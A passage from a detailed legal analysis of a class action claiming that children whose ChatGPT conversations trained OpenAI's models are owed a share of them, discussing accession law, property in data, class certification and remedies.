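The plaintiffs' formula also fits these sections awkwardly. They want a share in proportion to the tokens each child supplied, but section 1031 awards the whole product. Sections 1029 and 1030 do divide a product between several people, but under section 1031 they don't apply to a wilful taker. Section 1029 also gives the maker credit for his work, which in OpenAI's case would be most of the value. The plaintiffs seem to combine the penalty for a wilful taker with a division meant for an innocent one. A judge might find that sensible,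 since millions of children can't each own ChatGPT, but the code doesn't provide for it.

### Who got the wine

The complaint presents the rule about grapes as settled history. In fact, the best-known statements of the example give the wine to the winemaker.

Roman jurists disagreed for generations about who owned a new thing made from someone else's materials. Sententiae Antiquae's *Who gets the mead?* (2015) quotes a passage about the dispute from the Digest, the emperor Justinian's collection of jurists' writings. Nerva and Proculus thought the maker owned the new thing, because it had previously belonged to nobody. Sabinus and Cassius thought it belonged to the owner of the materials, because a thing can't exist without what it is made of.

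Justinian's Institutes, a textbook from 533 that the Ames Foundation reproduces in translation, adopted a compromise. If something made from another person's materials can be turned back into those materials, their owner gets it, and otherwise the maker does. The owner of the bronze gets a cup made from it because the cup can be melted down, while a winemaker keeps wine made from someone else's grapes because it can't be turned back into grapes. A trained model resembles the wine, since OpenAI can't reverse the training to recover the conversations.

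William Blackstone, whose *Commentaries* of the 1760s shaped American legal education, repeated the example and the result. In his account, which makes no exception for a thief, the winemaker keeps the wine and pays for the grapes.

The exception comes from a New York dispute about whisky. Two distillers, Silsbury and Calkins, had made the whisky from corn that belonged to a man named Wood. Wood's creditors had it seized for his debts, and the distillers sued, claiming it was theirs. The first ruling, written by Judge Nelson in *Silsbury v. McCoon* (1844), favoured them. When the case came back, the defence offered to prove that the distillers had known the corn was Wood's.

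Bronson thought this made no difference in *Silsbury and Calkins v. McCoon and Sherman* (1847). He wrote that a man who turns stolen iron ore into watch springs worth a thousand times as much should neither be hanged nor lose all the watch springs. Giving them to the owner of the ore would be "more than a just measure of redress". His argument strongly supports OpenAI's position, because the gap in value between a conversation and a leading language model is far larger than the gap between ore and watch springs.

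New York's highest court reversed him in *Silsbury and Calkins v. McCoon and Sherman* (1850). It relied on another passage of the Digest, which says that someone who knowingly makes wine from another's grapes must produce the wine. It also showed that Bronson's rule led to an odd result, since a thief who smelted stolen ore into iron would owe only the value of the ore. Yet if he stole finished iron and sold it to an honest cutler, the cutler could lose the knives he made from it, because the iron was still recognisable. The court therefore held that if the distillers had knowingly used Wood's corn, the whisky was Wood's, and it ordered a new trial.

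Cooley, writing for the Michigan Supreme Court in *Wetherbee v. Green* (1871), considered the case of an innocent taker. George Wetherbee had cut timber worth $25 and made it into barrel hoops worth nearly $700, believing that he had permission from someone entitled to give it. Cooley held that if Wetherbee could prove his good faith, he would keep the hoops and pay damages for the timber. He gave the most weight to how much each side had contributed to the value. He wrote that a plank might be easy to find inside a church organ, but nobody would give the organ to the plank's owner. He declined to say what would happen to a wilful taker, and hinted that the New York court might have gone too far.

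California enacted its sections a year later. Section 1028 resembles Cooley's test of relative value, while section 1031 resembles the New York rule, probably because California took much of its Civil Code from a draft that the lawyer David Dudley Field had prepared for New York.

The plaintiffs' comparison is therefore correct for a knowing thief in California, but not for anyone who took the grapes by mistake. Doe's lawyers can't use it until they show that OpenAI's conduct was wilful.

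### Whether OpenAI acted wilfully

OpenAI certainly meant to train on users' conversations. What it would dispute is that it knew it lacked consent.

On that point OpenAI looks much like Wetherbee, who also relied on a permission he thought was good. But Wetherbee checked who owned the land before he bought the timber. A firm of land agents gave him a record that named the man he was dealing with as an owner. On the plaintiffs' account, OpenAI never contacted a parent, although its own terms required a parent's permission. Under California law, a minor's word about parental consent also hasn't counted since January 2022. Cooley put reckless disregard of another's rights in the same class as wilful wrongdoing, and a judge could well find such disregard here, but section 1031 mentions only wilful use.

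The plaintiffs have made it harder for themselves to claim the value of the product. According to Bot Mutiny, they call section 6701 of the Family Code a strict liability rule, meaning it applies whatever the company knew, so that their case covers every minor who clicked "Continue", including those who lied about their age. This helps them build a large class. But if a 16-year-old typed that he was 25 and never gave any sign of being younger, OpenAI didn't wilfully use a child's data without a parent's consent. The daughter, who twice told ChatGPT that she was 12, has a much better claim to the product's value than he does.

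### Whether a conversation is property

Section 1031 gives the product to "the owner of the material", so this claim requires that somebody own the material. The attempt to void the terms raises the same issue, because the most promising exception in section 6701 covers contracts about personal property. If a conversation isn't property, the plaintiffs could lose both arguments.

*Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990) is the strongest precedent against the plaintiffs. John Moore had leukaemia, and surgeons at the UCLA Medical Center removed his spleen in 1976. According to his complaint, his doctor, David Golde, already knew that his cells might be valuable and didn't tell him. For seven years Moore travelled from Seattle to give blood, bone marrow and other samples. When he asked whether they had any commercial value, the defendants said no. Meanwhile Golde used Moore's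 cells to develop a cell line, a population of cells that can keep growing in a laboratory, and the university patented it.

Moore sued for conversion, which means interfering with someone's ownership or possession of personal property. He claimed an interest in every product that the defendants might ever make from his cells. The California Supreme Court rejected the claim. It doubted that Moore still owned the cells once they had left his body, and held that the patented cell line could not be his because it was "factually and legally distinct" from them. The patent rewarded the difficult work of getting human cells to survive in culture. A language model is surely at least as distinct from a user's chats as the cell line was from Moore's cells.

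Doe's lawyers can distinguish *Moore* in several ways. The court worried that conversion would make innocent researchers liable if they received cells from a tissue bank without knowing that the patient objected, but OpenAI collected the children's data itself. The court also relied on state laws about the disposal of human tissue, which have nothing to do with chat logs. And it pointed out that the genetic material the researchers wanted was the same in every person, unlike a name or a face, whereas the daughter's selfies show her face.

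Justice Allen Broussard, who dissented on conversion, is more helpful to Doe. He argued that, whatever Moore owned after doctors removed his spleen, he clearly had the right beforehand to decide how they could use it, and that Golde had interfered with that right by hiding the facts. Doe can make the same argument about a child who had complete control of a photo until she uploaded it under an invalid permission. But Broussard didn't think that Moore would necessarily recover the value of the patent or the products. If most of that value came from the researchers' work, he wrote, Moore's damages would be limited accordingly. Even a judge who adopted his reasoning might award Doe something closer to the value of the data than the value of the product.

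The plaintiffs' best authority is *Kremen v. Cohen* (2003). Gary Kremen had registered the domain name sex.com. Stephen Cohen obtained it by sending a forged letter to the registrar, Network Solutions, which transferred the name without checking. Kremen sued the registrar for conversion, and the Ninth Circuit held that a domain name is property under California law, although it has no physical form. The court asked whether the interest was precisely defined, whether someone could possess or control it exclusively, and whether Kremen had a legitimate claim to that exclusivity.

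A stored conversation is easy to define, and a child has a reasonable claim to keep her private messages private. Exclusive control is harder to show, because any number of computers can hold the same message. By contrast, only one person can hold the domain sex.com at a time, so Kremen lost it when Cohen got it.

Federal trial judges in California have disagreed about whether personal information is property, and Judge Lucy Koh has ruled both ways. In *Low v. LinkedIn* (2012), she rejected a conversion claim over users' browsing histories. In *Calhoun v. Google* (2021), she let a claim under California's theft statute go ahead, reasoning that users have a property interest in their personal information. The earlier suit over scraped text relied on theories about economic interests in personal data, which Yannella and Dickens (2023) described as novel in *OpenAI Class Action Likely to Increase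 Scrutiny of Webscraping and Data Collection*. The scraped information was already public, so a claim to control what children shared in private should be easier to accept.

A similar claim succeeded in *CTC Real Estate Services v. Lepe* (2006), a California case about identity theft. A thief had used the victim's identity to borrow money and buy a house. The lender foreclosed, and the sale produced more than the debt. The California Court of Appeal held that the victim could claim the surplus, even though the victim had put no money into the house. The victim's identifying information was valuable enough to support a claim to what the thief had gained with it. However, the thief had used one person's identity to buy one house, so the court did not have to work out how much of the house came from that identity.

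On balance, a judge could treat the children's conversations as property for some purposes without departing from precedent. Treating the model as the children's property would be a much bigger step, and *Moore* is a strong reason to expect that a federal judge would not take it.

### What copying takes away

Grapes that go into wine are gone. A child who uploads a photo to ChatGPT still has the photo.

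The wording of the accession sections suggests that the legislators of 1872 had physical materials in mind, not data. Section 1032 lets the owner ask for the same material back, matched by "quantity, weight, measure, and quality". For a conversation, this would mean a download of the chat history, which would leave the child no better off. OpenAI couldn't force her to accept a download in place of the product, because the choice belongs to the owner.

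The plaintiffs would answer that the child lost control over who uses the photo and for what. This reply has some legal support. In his *Moore* opinion, Broussard cited the general American rule that someone who seriously violates another's right to control how a thing is used can be liable for conversion. The law also makes people pay for stealing a trade secret, even though the owner still knows it.

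Accession can also apply to intangible things. Merrill's *Accession and Original Ownership* includes the rights to derivative works under intellectual property law, such as a novelist's right to control a film of the book. But legislators created those rights by statute and set limits on them, and no comparable statute gives people a general right over whatever others learn from their messages. Merrill also says accession gives a new resource to the owner of the property "most prominently connected" with it. A novel plainly has that connection to its film, but no single child's conversations have it to a language model.

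### Tracing a conversation into a model

Under section 1031, the owner gets the product only "if its identity can be traced". Much would therefore depend on what counts as tracing, and the whisky case supports a broad definition that favors the plaintiffs.

The higher court disagreed with Bronson that it was almost impossible to connect whisky with the corn it came from. Witnesses could follow the corn from hand to hand through the distillery, so the court found that proving the connection was no harder than proving that a man's gold had gone into a cup. By that standard, the plaintiffs would need evidence that OpenAI kept the daughter's selfie, put it into a training dataset and trained a particular model on that dataset. They wouldn't have to find the selfie among the model's parameters. OpenAI presumably has such records for at least some models, and the plaintiffs could demand them if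 the case gets far enough for the two sides to exchange evidence.

Records of this kind would show that the data was used in training, but not what it contributed to the resulting models. The New York court treated the whisky as the product of Wood's corn and didn't have to account for other people's grain. OpenAI's models come from trillions of tokens of web pages, books, computer code and other users' conversations, as well as the work of the people who designed and refined them.

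Cooley repeats a harsh old rule from an earlier commentator that a man who wilfully mixes his neighbour's corn with his own, so that nobody can tell them apart, loses the whole heap. If a court applied this to ChatGPT, the children would own all of it, and so would every novelist whose book OpenAI had used without permission. No judge will do that, and the church organ is a better guide because it shows that a material can be traceable and still add almost nothing to the value of the finished product. Cooley was writing about an innocent maker, but his point about relative value seems hard to ignore for a product as large as ChatGPT.

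Technical evidence might help a few class members. Language models sometimes memorise text and repeat it word for word, and a child whose own message was reproduced this way would have excellent proof that it was used in training. But models mostly memorise text that appears many times in the training data, and a private conversation usually appears once. Researchers can also estimate how much a given example influenced a model's output, but for very large models these estimates are approximate and take a lot of computation.

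The tracing gets harder over time. A conversation from 2023 may have helped train a model that OpenAI has since retired, and OpenAI may have trained its successor partly on text the old model generated. Bronson warned that an owner who could follow corn into whisky could follow it "so long as matter endures", and the plaintiffs' theory has no obvious limit either.

### Claiming the gain without owning the product

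The plaintiffs' best reply is that they don't need to own anything. The man who borrowed his neighbour's car to make deliveries can owe the neighbour his earnings, even though the neighbour never owned them. Similarly, a court can order a wilful wrongdoer to give up a gain without deciding that it belonged to the victim from the start.

This idea is as old as the rule about grapes. The Ames Foundation's text of the Institutes goes on to discuss a man who weaves another's purple thread into his own cloth. The owner of the thread loses it, because it is now part of the cloth, but can still sue a thief personally for compensation. *Moore* works in a similar way. The court refused Moore an interest in the cell line but let him sue Golde for failing to disclose his financial interest. (That claim depended on a doctor's duty to his patient, and the court noted that the university and the drug companies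 owed Moore no such duty themselves. OpenAI would say that it is in their position.)

The plaintiffs seem to have planned for this. Bot Mutiny's account of the complaint mentions a claim for unjust enrichment but none for conversion, so the plaintiffs can use the grapes to illustrate fairness without having to prove each element of accession. The Ninth Circuit's ruling on Facebook's tracking would answer the objection about copying, since the users in that case had lost nothing either. Tracing would also matter less, although the plaintiffs would still have to connect the gain with the data.

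The necessary state of mind might also be easier to show. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Restitution and Unjust Enrichment* (2011), a summary of American law that judges often consult, a "conscious wrongdoer" must give up the net profit attributable to the wrong. The term covers someone who acts despite a known risk of violating another person's rights. A company that requires parental permission but never checks for it could fit that description, at least for users it had reason to think were children.

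But the Restatement's rule requires a wrong, and a void contract isn't necessarily one. When a contract simply fails, a court normally makes each side pay for what it received, which here means the reasonable value of the data. It takes away profits when the defendant has done something worse, such as committing fraud, betraying a trust or invading someone's privacy. A theory based on the laws on minors' contracts therefore leads more naturally to the value of the data than to the value of the product. To claim the product's value, Doe's lawyers will have to persuade the judge that OpenAI's collection of the data was itself wrongful. They can point to COPPA for the daughter, but they would need another basis for her 16-year-old brother.

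## Deciding who is in the class

The daughter and her brother already need different arguments about why OpenAI's use of their data was wrongful. Their lawyers also want to represent everyone else in the country who joined ChatGPT as a minor, probably more than ten million people. A judge will have to decide whether one lawsuit can settle all those claims.

### What the definition requires

As Bot Mutiny quotes it, the proposed class is everyone in the United States who clicked "Continue" on ChatGPT's terms while under 18 and "subsequently provided one or more tokens of data" from November 2022 onwards. Blanco gives the end date as 13 October 2026, the day Doe sued.

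To be in the class, a person must have typed something to ChatGPT as a minor. A girl who opened an account at 15 and never typed anything is outside it because she gave OpenAI nothing to return, but even typing "hi" would have put her in it.

The class definition depends on a person's age when they signed up, not when they produced the data. It therefore includes someone who signed up a week before turning 18 and used ChatGPT only as an adult, which is hard to justify. The definition also doesn't mention training, so it covers people whose conversations OpenAI never trained on. Plaintiffs can usually narrow a definition before certification, and Doe's lawyers will probably have to.

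| Person | Within the wording? | What the two sides would dispute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A 12-year-old with her own account | Yes | Very little |
| A 17-year-old who typed that she was 21 | Yes | Whether the false age weakens her claim |
| A 20-year-old who joined at 16 | Yes | Whether he accepted the terms again as an adult, and whether he is too late |
| Someone who never made an account | Probably not | Whether any other click counts |
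| Someone who turned training off | Yes | Whether OpenAI gained anything from the data |
| A pupil on a school account | Unclear | Whether the pupil or the school accepted the terms |

The 12-year-old is the clearest case for inclusion, because the definition has no minimum age. If sign-up works as the plaintiffs describe, Doe's daughter must have overstated her age to get in, as the 17-year-old did, but she later told ChatGPT her real age.

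The class definition leaves out children who used ChatGPT without an account. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) notes that people can use ChatGPT without signing up. These children give OpenAI the same kind of data as children with accounts, and their parents have agreed to no more than other parents have. The plaintiffs may have left them out because they want payment by token, and OpenAI would struggle to connect these children's messages to a person. The definition also excludes a child who uses a parent's account, because the parent was the one who clicked to agree.

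A school that buys ChatGPT has its own contract with OpenAI. If a pupil also has to click "Continue" when she first logs in, she fits the class definition, but OpenAI can argue that its permission comes from the school. The plaintiffs would lose little by excluding university accounts, whose data OpenAI does not train on by default.

### How many people that is

The only figure from the plaintiffs is "millions" of young users, as Law360 reports. Surveys allow a rough estimate.

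The best starting point is a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, conducted in September and October 2025. *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025) reports that 59 percent of them used ChatGPT, ranging from 51 percent of those aged 13 and 14 to 64 percent of those aged 15 to 17. About 21.5 million Americans are aged 13 to 17, so 59 percent is 12.7 million, or between 12.0 and 13.4 million given the survey's margin of error of 3.3 percentage points.

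The class also includes people who used ChatGPT as minors and have turned 18 since its launch. About 4.3 million people turn 18 each year, including those who never used ChatGPT. Earlier Pew surveys found that 13 percent of teenagers had used ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2023 and 26 percent in 2024.

The evidence is weaker for younger children. In March 2026, Common Sense Media found that 58 percent of children aged 9 to 12 had used an AI chatbot. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), based on another Common Sense Media survey, puts the figure at nearly half, possibly because that survey concentrates on free time. Neither figure is specific to ChatGPT. Among the teenagers in Pew's survey who used chatbots, 92 percent used ChatGPT, but younger children may differ. The table assumes that half of children aged 9 to 12 have used a chatbot,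 and that between half and nine-tenths of those users have used ChatGPT.

| Group in October 2026 | Population | Share who used ChatGPT as minors | Users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aged 9–12 | 16.5 million | 25–45% (assumed) | 4.1–7.4 million |
| Aged 13–17 | 21.5 million | 59% | 12.7 million |
| Turned 18 in the past year | 4.3 million | 64% | 2.8 million |
| Turned 18 one to two years ago | 4.3 million | 45% (assumed) | 1.9 million |
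| Turned 18 two to three years ago | 4.3 million | 26% | 1.1 million |
| Turned 18 three to four years ago | 4.3 million | 13% | 0.6 million |
| Total | | | 23–27 million |

These surveys measure how many people used ChatGPT, but not how many had their own accounts, and the class consists only of people who clicked "Continue". The class would have about 12 or 13 million members if half of the users had their own accounts, and 19 to 21 million if four-fifths did.

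Some of the inputs are probably too low. The 2023 and 2024 figures count only use for schoolwork, the 2025 figure is a year old, and the table leaves out children under 9. But the guess about accounts matters more than any of these. OpenAI could replace it with a real number, at least for users who gave their true age.

### What Rule 23 asks for

Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs class actions in federal court. Part (a) has four requirements: the class must have too many members to join individually, the members must share at least one question of law or fact, the named plaintiffs' claims must be typical of the class, and the named plaintiffs must be able to protect everyone's interests. The class must also fit one of the types in part (b). Doe will have to support all of this with evidence, not just allegations.

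The class has enough members. It should also meet the requirement of common questions, which the U.S. Supreme Court made stricter in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011). The Court rejected a class of about 1.5 million women suing Wal-Mart over pay and promotion, because thousands of local managers had made the decisions and nothing connected those decisions. It required a question whose answer would settle something important for every member at once. Whether a child's click can count as a parent's consent is such a question, and so is whether section 6701 makes the terms void.

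Typicality is harder to show. Doe's children joined in January and February 2026, so they contributed nothing to models that OpenAI finished training in 2023, 2024 or 2025. Both are still minors and live in Hawaii. Named plaintiffs don't have to match every member, but these two would be poor representatives of someone who used ChatGPT through high school and is now at college. Doe's lawyers could fix most of these problems by adding another plaintiff, ideally a Californian who joined at 16 in 2024 and is now 18.

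Class members may also have conflicting interests. If a court declared the terms void for every minor, OpenAI might block teenagers until a parent verified their accounts. Many members still use ChatGPT and might prefer to keep their access. This conflict is speculative, and I doubt a judge would refuse certification over it alone.

### Whether individual differences would take over

Class actions for money usually proceed under Rule 23(b)(3), which requires that common questions predominate over individual ones and that a class action be better than the alternatives. The second requirement is easy to meet when each claim is so small, but the first could defeat the case.

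If the terms were void, the judge wouldn't need to ask which class members had cancelled them, but OpenAI could still argue that many families consented in some other way. Some parents helped their children sign up, and others have linked their accounts to their teenagers'. Children's knowledge also varies. When Common Sense Media asked children aged 9 to 17 whether AI chatbots might use what people tell them for training, 71 percent correctly said they might, but only 24 percent were sure. OpenAI would use such figures to argue that a court must examine consent person by person. The plaintiffs would reply that children can know about a practice without agreeing to it.

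Members would be owed different amounts, but in the Ninth Circuit that doesn't defeat certification by itself. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Comcast v. Behrend* (2013), the plaintiffs still need a method of measuring the award that matches their theory of what OpenAI did wrong.

### Which state's law applies

Doe can't rely on void terms to choose California law, so she needs another reason for the judge to apply it to a child in Ohio.

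*Mazza v. American Honda* (2012) is a serious obstacle. Drivers said that Honda's advertising had exaggerated what a collision-avoidance system in some Acura cars could do, and the trial judge certified a nationwide class under California law. The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision. It accepted that California had a substantial connection with the claims, because Honda's American headquarters, its advertising agency and about a fifth of the class were there, but it didn't think that was enough to apply California law to the whole class.

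California's test for choosing between state laws has three steps. The court asks whether the laws differ, whether each state has an interest in applying its own, and which state's interest would be harmed more if its law were not applied. The Ninth Circuit concluded that each driver's consumer protection claim should be governed by the law of the state where the driver bought or leased the car. It also noted that unjust enrichment rules vary materially between states.

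So Doe can't rely on OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters alone. Her lawyers can argue that Honda's customers saw advertisements and bought cars locally, while OpenAI made one set of decisions about everyone's data in California. They can add that Ohio has no interest in denying protection to its own children. But the Ninth Circuit said in *Mazza* that states also have an interest in setting the limits of liability for companies that do business there.

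Differences between state laws would affect members' claims. Iowa and Kansas, two of the states now suing OpenAI, have statutes that stop minors from cancelling a contract if their lies about their age gave the other side good reason to think they were adults. The 17-year-old who typed that she was 21 could therefore have a decent claim in California and a very weak one in Kansas.

The natural fallback is a class of Californians. They make up about 12 percent of the country's population, so by the estimate above the class would have roughly 1.4 to 2.5 million members. Doe's children could not represent it because neither lives in California.

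A nationwide class is easier to get in a settlement. In 2019, the Ninth Circuit upheld a nationwide settlement over Hyundai and Kia's fuel economy claims without a full comparison of state laws, because no objector had shown that another state's law should apply. OpenAI might want a nationwide class in a settlement, because that would end claims across the country.

### Members who are now adults

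Roughly 6 million of the users in the estimate have turned 18. If their contracts are voidable, OpenAI will say that those who kept using ChatGPT ratified them, meaning they accepted the contracts as adults instead of cancelling them. A 20-year-old who joined at 16 has had two years as an adult to cancel, and a judge could easily find that they waited too long.

Nobody can ratify a void contract, but OpenAI may not need ratification, because it updates its terms from time to time and an adult who accepts a new version makes a new contract. That contract would probably cover the data he has supplied since. If its arbitration clause is broad enough, it could also send his claims about messages from when he was 16 to an arbitrator. In the Ninth Circuit, though, a company generally needs to give reasonably clear notice of its terms and get an unambiguous sign of agreement, so continuing to chat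 after an email about the update may not be enough.

He may also have missed the deadline to sue. California courts usually allow two years for an unjust enrichment claim like this one, or three if it rests on fraud or mistake. State law doesn't count the time while a person is a minor, so he had until his 20th or 21st birthday to sue over data he sent before turning 18. Doe's lawsuit paused the time limit for everyone in the proposed class, under the Supreme Court's decision in *American Pipe v. Utah* (1974), but it can't revive a claim that had already expired.

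With a two-year limit, people who were 20 or older on 13 October 2026 would lose their claims over data they sent as minors. They could argue that they could not reasonably have discovered the facts sooner, but OpenAI's terms and settings disclosed the training. In the table above, this limit removes about 1.7 million of 23 to 27 million users, which would not change the case much. Time limits are a bigger threat to a class that includes data people sent as adults, because the limit on those claims began running as soon as they sent the data.

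### Members whose data OpenAI never used for training

To sue in federal court, a person needs standing, which requires a concrete injury. The Supreme Court applied this requirement to class members in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit reporting company, had marked 8,185 people's files with an alert that they might be on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. It had compared only their names with the list. Sergio Ramirez learned of the alert on his file when a car dealer refused to sell to him.

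TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of the class members to businesses during the period at issue, and the Court held that those people had standing to claim damages for the false alert. The other 6,332 lacked standing because nobody outside the company had seen their files, though the files were just as wrong.

A teenager who turned training off on her first day seems to be in a similar position to those 6,332 people. OpenAI has her messages, but it hasn't used them for training, the use at the centre of the lawsuit. The Ninth Circuit's ruling on Facebook's tracking gives people standing to claim profits that a company earned from their data, but it is hard to say what those profits are in her case. The ruling also came a year before *TransUnion*.

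She could argue that OpenAI invaded her privacy by collecting intimate information without valid permission. The Ninth Circuit took a narrow view of such injuries in *Popa v. Microsoft* (2025), holding that a visitor to a pet supply website had no standing to sue over software that recorded her activity there. Photos and questions about a child's body are much more private than that, so she might well have standing, but a privacy injury gives her no obvious claim to a share of the profits from training.

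The effect of uninjured class members on certification is less clear. The Supreme Court said in *TransUnion* that every class member needs standing to recover damages, but left open whether they all need it before a judge certifies the class. It took up that question in *Labcorp v. Davis*, then dismissed the case in 2025 without deciding it. In the Ninth Circuit, under *Olean v. Bumble Bee* (2022), uninjured members don't automatically prevent certification. The judge considers whether identifying them would dominate the case.

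The simplest solution would be to limit the class to people whose data OpenAI used in training. Identifying them should be manageable, since OpenAI presumably knows which accounts had training turned off and may also have records of which conversations went into its datasets. Doe's lawyers would need those records before they could say who qualifies.

### Finding members who gave a false age

OpenAI can search its records for users who said they were between 13 and 17. That search would miss a 15-year-old who said she was 22, and the plaintiffs want her in the class. OpenAI may argue that a class is improper if nobody can readily list its members.

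The Ninth Circuit rejected that argument in *Briseno v. ConAgra* (2017). Shoppers had sued over Wesson cooking oil labelled "100% Natural", and ConAgra pointed out that few people keep receipts for it. The court held that Rule 23 does not separately require an administratively feasible way to identify class members. A judge can consider the difficulty of identifying them when deciding whether a class action is manageable, and the company can challenge doubtful claims later. Some other federal appeals courts are stricter, so Doe benefits from having sued in California.

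Members of Doe's class should also be easier to identify than people who once bought cooking oil. A claimant could give the email address on the account and a copy of her birth certificate. If the certificate shows that she was born in June 2008 and OpenAI's records show that the account was opened in March 2024, she was 15 at the time. OpenAI would still need to check that the account was hers, but it would not have to rely on her memory.

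OpenAI's age prediction system could help notify class members. The company began using it on personal accounts in January 2026 to estimate whether a user is under 18, based on signals such as the user's stated age, how long the account has existed and when the user is usually active. The court could have OpenAI send a notice to every account the system marked as likely belonging to a minor.

OpenAI's age-prediction system would be a poor way to decide who gets paid. OpenAI designed it to treat people as minors when their age is uncertain, so it will include some adults. It also estimates a user's current age, which doesn't help identify someone who joined at 16 in 2023 and is 19 today. But if the system classified a user as a minor and OpenAI kept training on her conversations, the plaintiffs would have much better evidence that the company acted wilfully, whatever age she entered.

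### Choosing between a (b)(2) and a (b)(3) class

Doe could avoid having to show that common questions predominate by using Rule 23(b)(2). It covers cases in which the defendant has treated the whole class the same way and a single order or declaration would help everyone. The judge doesn't have to let members opt out.

The two declarations, on parental consent and on the terms, suit a (b)(2) class well. But a ruling on how OpenAI should treat minors in future would not help a 21-year-old, so the judge would probably limit the class to people who are still under 18. Doe's son will turn 18 within about two years, perhaps before a trial.

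The demand for money doesn't fit a (b)(2) class, because the Supreme Court held unanimously in *Dukes* that claims for individualised payments don't belong in one. Doe's lawyers could describe the equity stake as one block of shares for the whole class, but they have asked for a division by token, which would give each member a different amount.

The most sensible request would be for two classes, one under Rule 23(b)(2) for the declarations and one under Rule 23(b)(3) for the money. If the judge thinks individual differences would overwhelm the claims for money, the judge could still certify a single issue under Rule 23(c)(4), such as whether the terms are void for minors. Winning on that issue would be valuable, but each class member would still have to bring a separate claim to be paid.

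Members of a (b)(3) class must receive the best notice that is practicable and a chance to opt out. OpenAI can email most account holders cheaply, but many of them are children, and a parent would normally decide whether a child stays in the class. An email to a 14-year-old works only if the child tells a parent, which is much the same weakness the plaintiffs see in the "Continue" button. The judge would probably also want advertising aimed at parents.

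## Choosing between shares, cash and other relief

Even if a judge certifies a class and the plaintiffs prove their claim, they won't necessarily get shares. A court could choose from five main forms of relief, and each requires different proof.

| Relief | What the plaintiffs must prove | In its favour | Against it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Money for the value of the data | OpenAI had no right to keep the data, and what the data was worth | It needs the least proof | It may be very small |
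| Disgorgement of profits | OpenAI knowingly violated their rights, and roughly what it earned by doing so | It doesn't depend on the children's losses | OpenAI may have no net profit |
| Constructive trust | OpenAI holds specific property that came from something of theirs | It includes any rise in value | The property is hard to identify |
| Shares | They have a right to ownership, and money would be inadequate | It uses none of OpenAI's cash | No settled rule supports it |
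| Deletion of data and models | They face continuing harm that money can't repair | It ends the use of the data | It pays nobody and could destroy valuable models |

### Paying for the data or giving up profits

Under section 51 of the Restatement (Third), someone who gained a benefit through misconduct must pay at least its market value, which can be the price of a licence. AI companies buy training data, so expert witnesses would have prices to compare, but they would struggle to find a lawful market in children's private conversations.

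Section 51 also contains the rule about a conscious wrongdoer's net profit. Judge Richard Seeborg relied on it in *Rodriguez v. Google LLC* (2026), a case in the court where Doe filed. Google had told users that turning off a setting would stop it from collecting certain data about their activity in other companies' apps, but it still collected the data in anonymised form. Seeborg held that California law lets people claim the profits a company makes by consciously interfering with their interest in personal data.

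To get those profits, plaintiffs in California must first show how much revenue the wrong produced, and the defendant then shows which costs to deduct. In *Rodriguez*, the users asked for $2.36 billion, but Seeborg rejected their estimate, which didn't compare what advertisers spent with what those advertisers would have spent if Google hadn't had the data. Doe's lawyers would similarly need to compare OpenAI's actual revenue with what it would have been without the children's conversations.

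Deducting costs could then reduce the claim to nothing, because OpenAI has spent more than it earned for most of the class period and may have no net profit to give up. This is probably a large part of why the plaintiffs want equity, since OpenAI's success has raised its valuation without producing profits.

They can argue that a higher valuation is also a gain, but that gain goes directly to shareholders, which among the four defendants mainly means the Foundation. OpenAI Group benefits indirectly, because it can raise more money for each share it sells.

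Even a successful claim for profits doesn't normally make the victim a part-owner of the defendant's business. Laycock, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *Brief of Remedies and Restitution Scholars*, describe a case about a film that MGM made from a plagiarised play. The playwrights could never have made the film themselves, but in 1940 the Supreme Court upheld an award that gave them 20 percent of its profits and no shares in MGM.

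### Why a constructive trust needs identifiable property

Suppose a thief steals a car, sells it for $20,000 and uses the money to buy shares that are now worth $90,000. Under section 55 of the Restatement, a court can declare that the thief holds the shares for the car's owner. Section 58 lets the owner follow her property from the car to the cash to the shares, because the thief exchanged one particular thing for another at each step. She therefore gets the full $90,000.

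California law has the same requirement. The IT Law Wiki, citing a 1995 California appeal, gives three conditions: there must be some property, the claimant must have a right to it, and someone else must have wrongfully acquired or kept it. In an example from the law firm Severson, a son held his elderly stepmother's money in a bank account under his own name, and everyone knew which account it was. After he died, his wife took the stepmother's name off the account.

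To get a constructive trust, Doe wouldn't have to show that OpenAI owed her children the kind of duty of loyalty that a trustee or lawyer owes. McCamus explains in *The Restatement (Third) of Restitution and Unjust Enrichment* that American law uses the constructive trust as a general remedy for unjust enrichment, while English law mostly limits it to relationships that carry such a duty.

A constructive trust would also put the class ahead of OpenAI's ordinary creditors. According to *Judicial imposition of a constructive trust on traceable property*, an owner who sues only for damages has to compete with the wrongdoer's other creditors. This priority would matter mainly if OpenAI became insolvent.

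The stored conversations are the easiest property to identify, but getting them back would be worth almost nothing. The trained models are worth far more, but the children's data is mixed with so much else in them. Section 59 of the Restatement deals with mixed funds. If a swindler puts several victims' money into one account, the victims can generally share what is left in proportion to what each lost. This rule is the closest thing in the Restatement to the plaintiffs' formula of payment by token. But tokens, unlike dollars, may differ in value, and one from a thoughtful correction may be worth much more to OpenAI than one from "hi". Most of the tokens also came from people outside the class.

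Two related remedies would help even less. An equitable lien, under section 56, gives the claimant security over property for a fixed debt, but no share of any rise in the property's value. Subrogation, under section 57, applies when someone uses the claimant's property to pay off a debt, and OpenAI didn't use the conversations that way.

Shares are harder to claim than models. OpenAI never exchanged the children's messages for stock the way the thief in the example exchanged the car for cash. Microsoft and other investors gave value for their shares, and a buyer who didn't know of someone else's claim normally keeps what he bought. OpenAI Group can't hold new shares in trust because they don't exist until it issues them.

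That leaves the Foundation's shares, which it received in the October 2025 restructuring in place of its earlier interest in the business. The business included models trained on users' conversations, so the plaintiffs could argue that the shares came indirectly from that data. A judge would probably find this connection too remote, because many other things also made the business valuable. The argument fails in any case for the two named children, who joined ChatGPT in 2026, when the Foundation already had its shares.

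### When damages would be enough

American courts distinguish legal remedies, chiefly damages, from equitable ones such as injunctions and constructive trusts. Traditionally, a court grants an equitable remedy only if the legal ones are inadequate.

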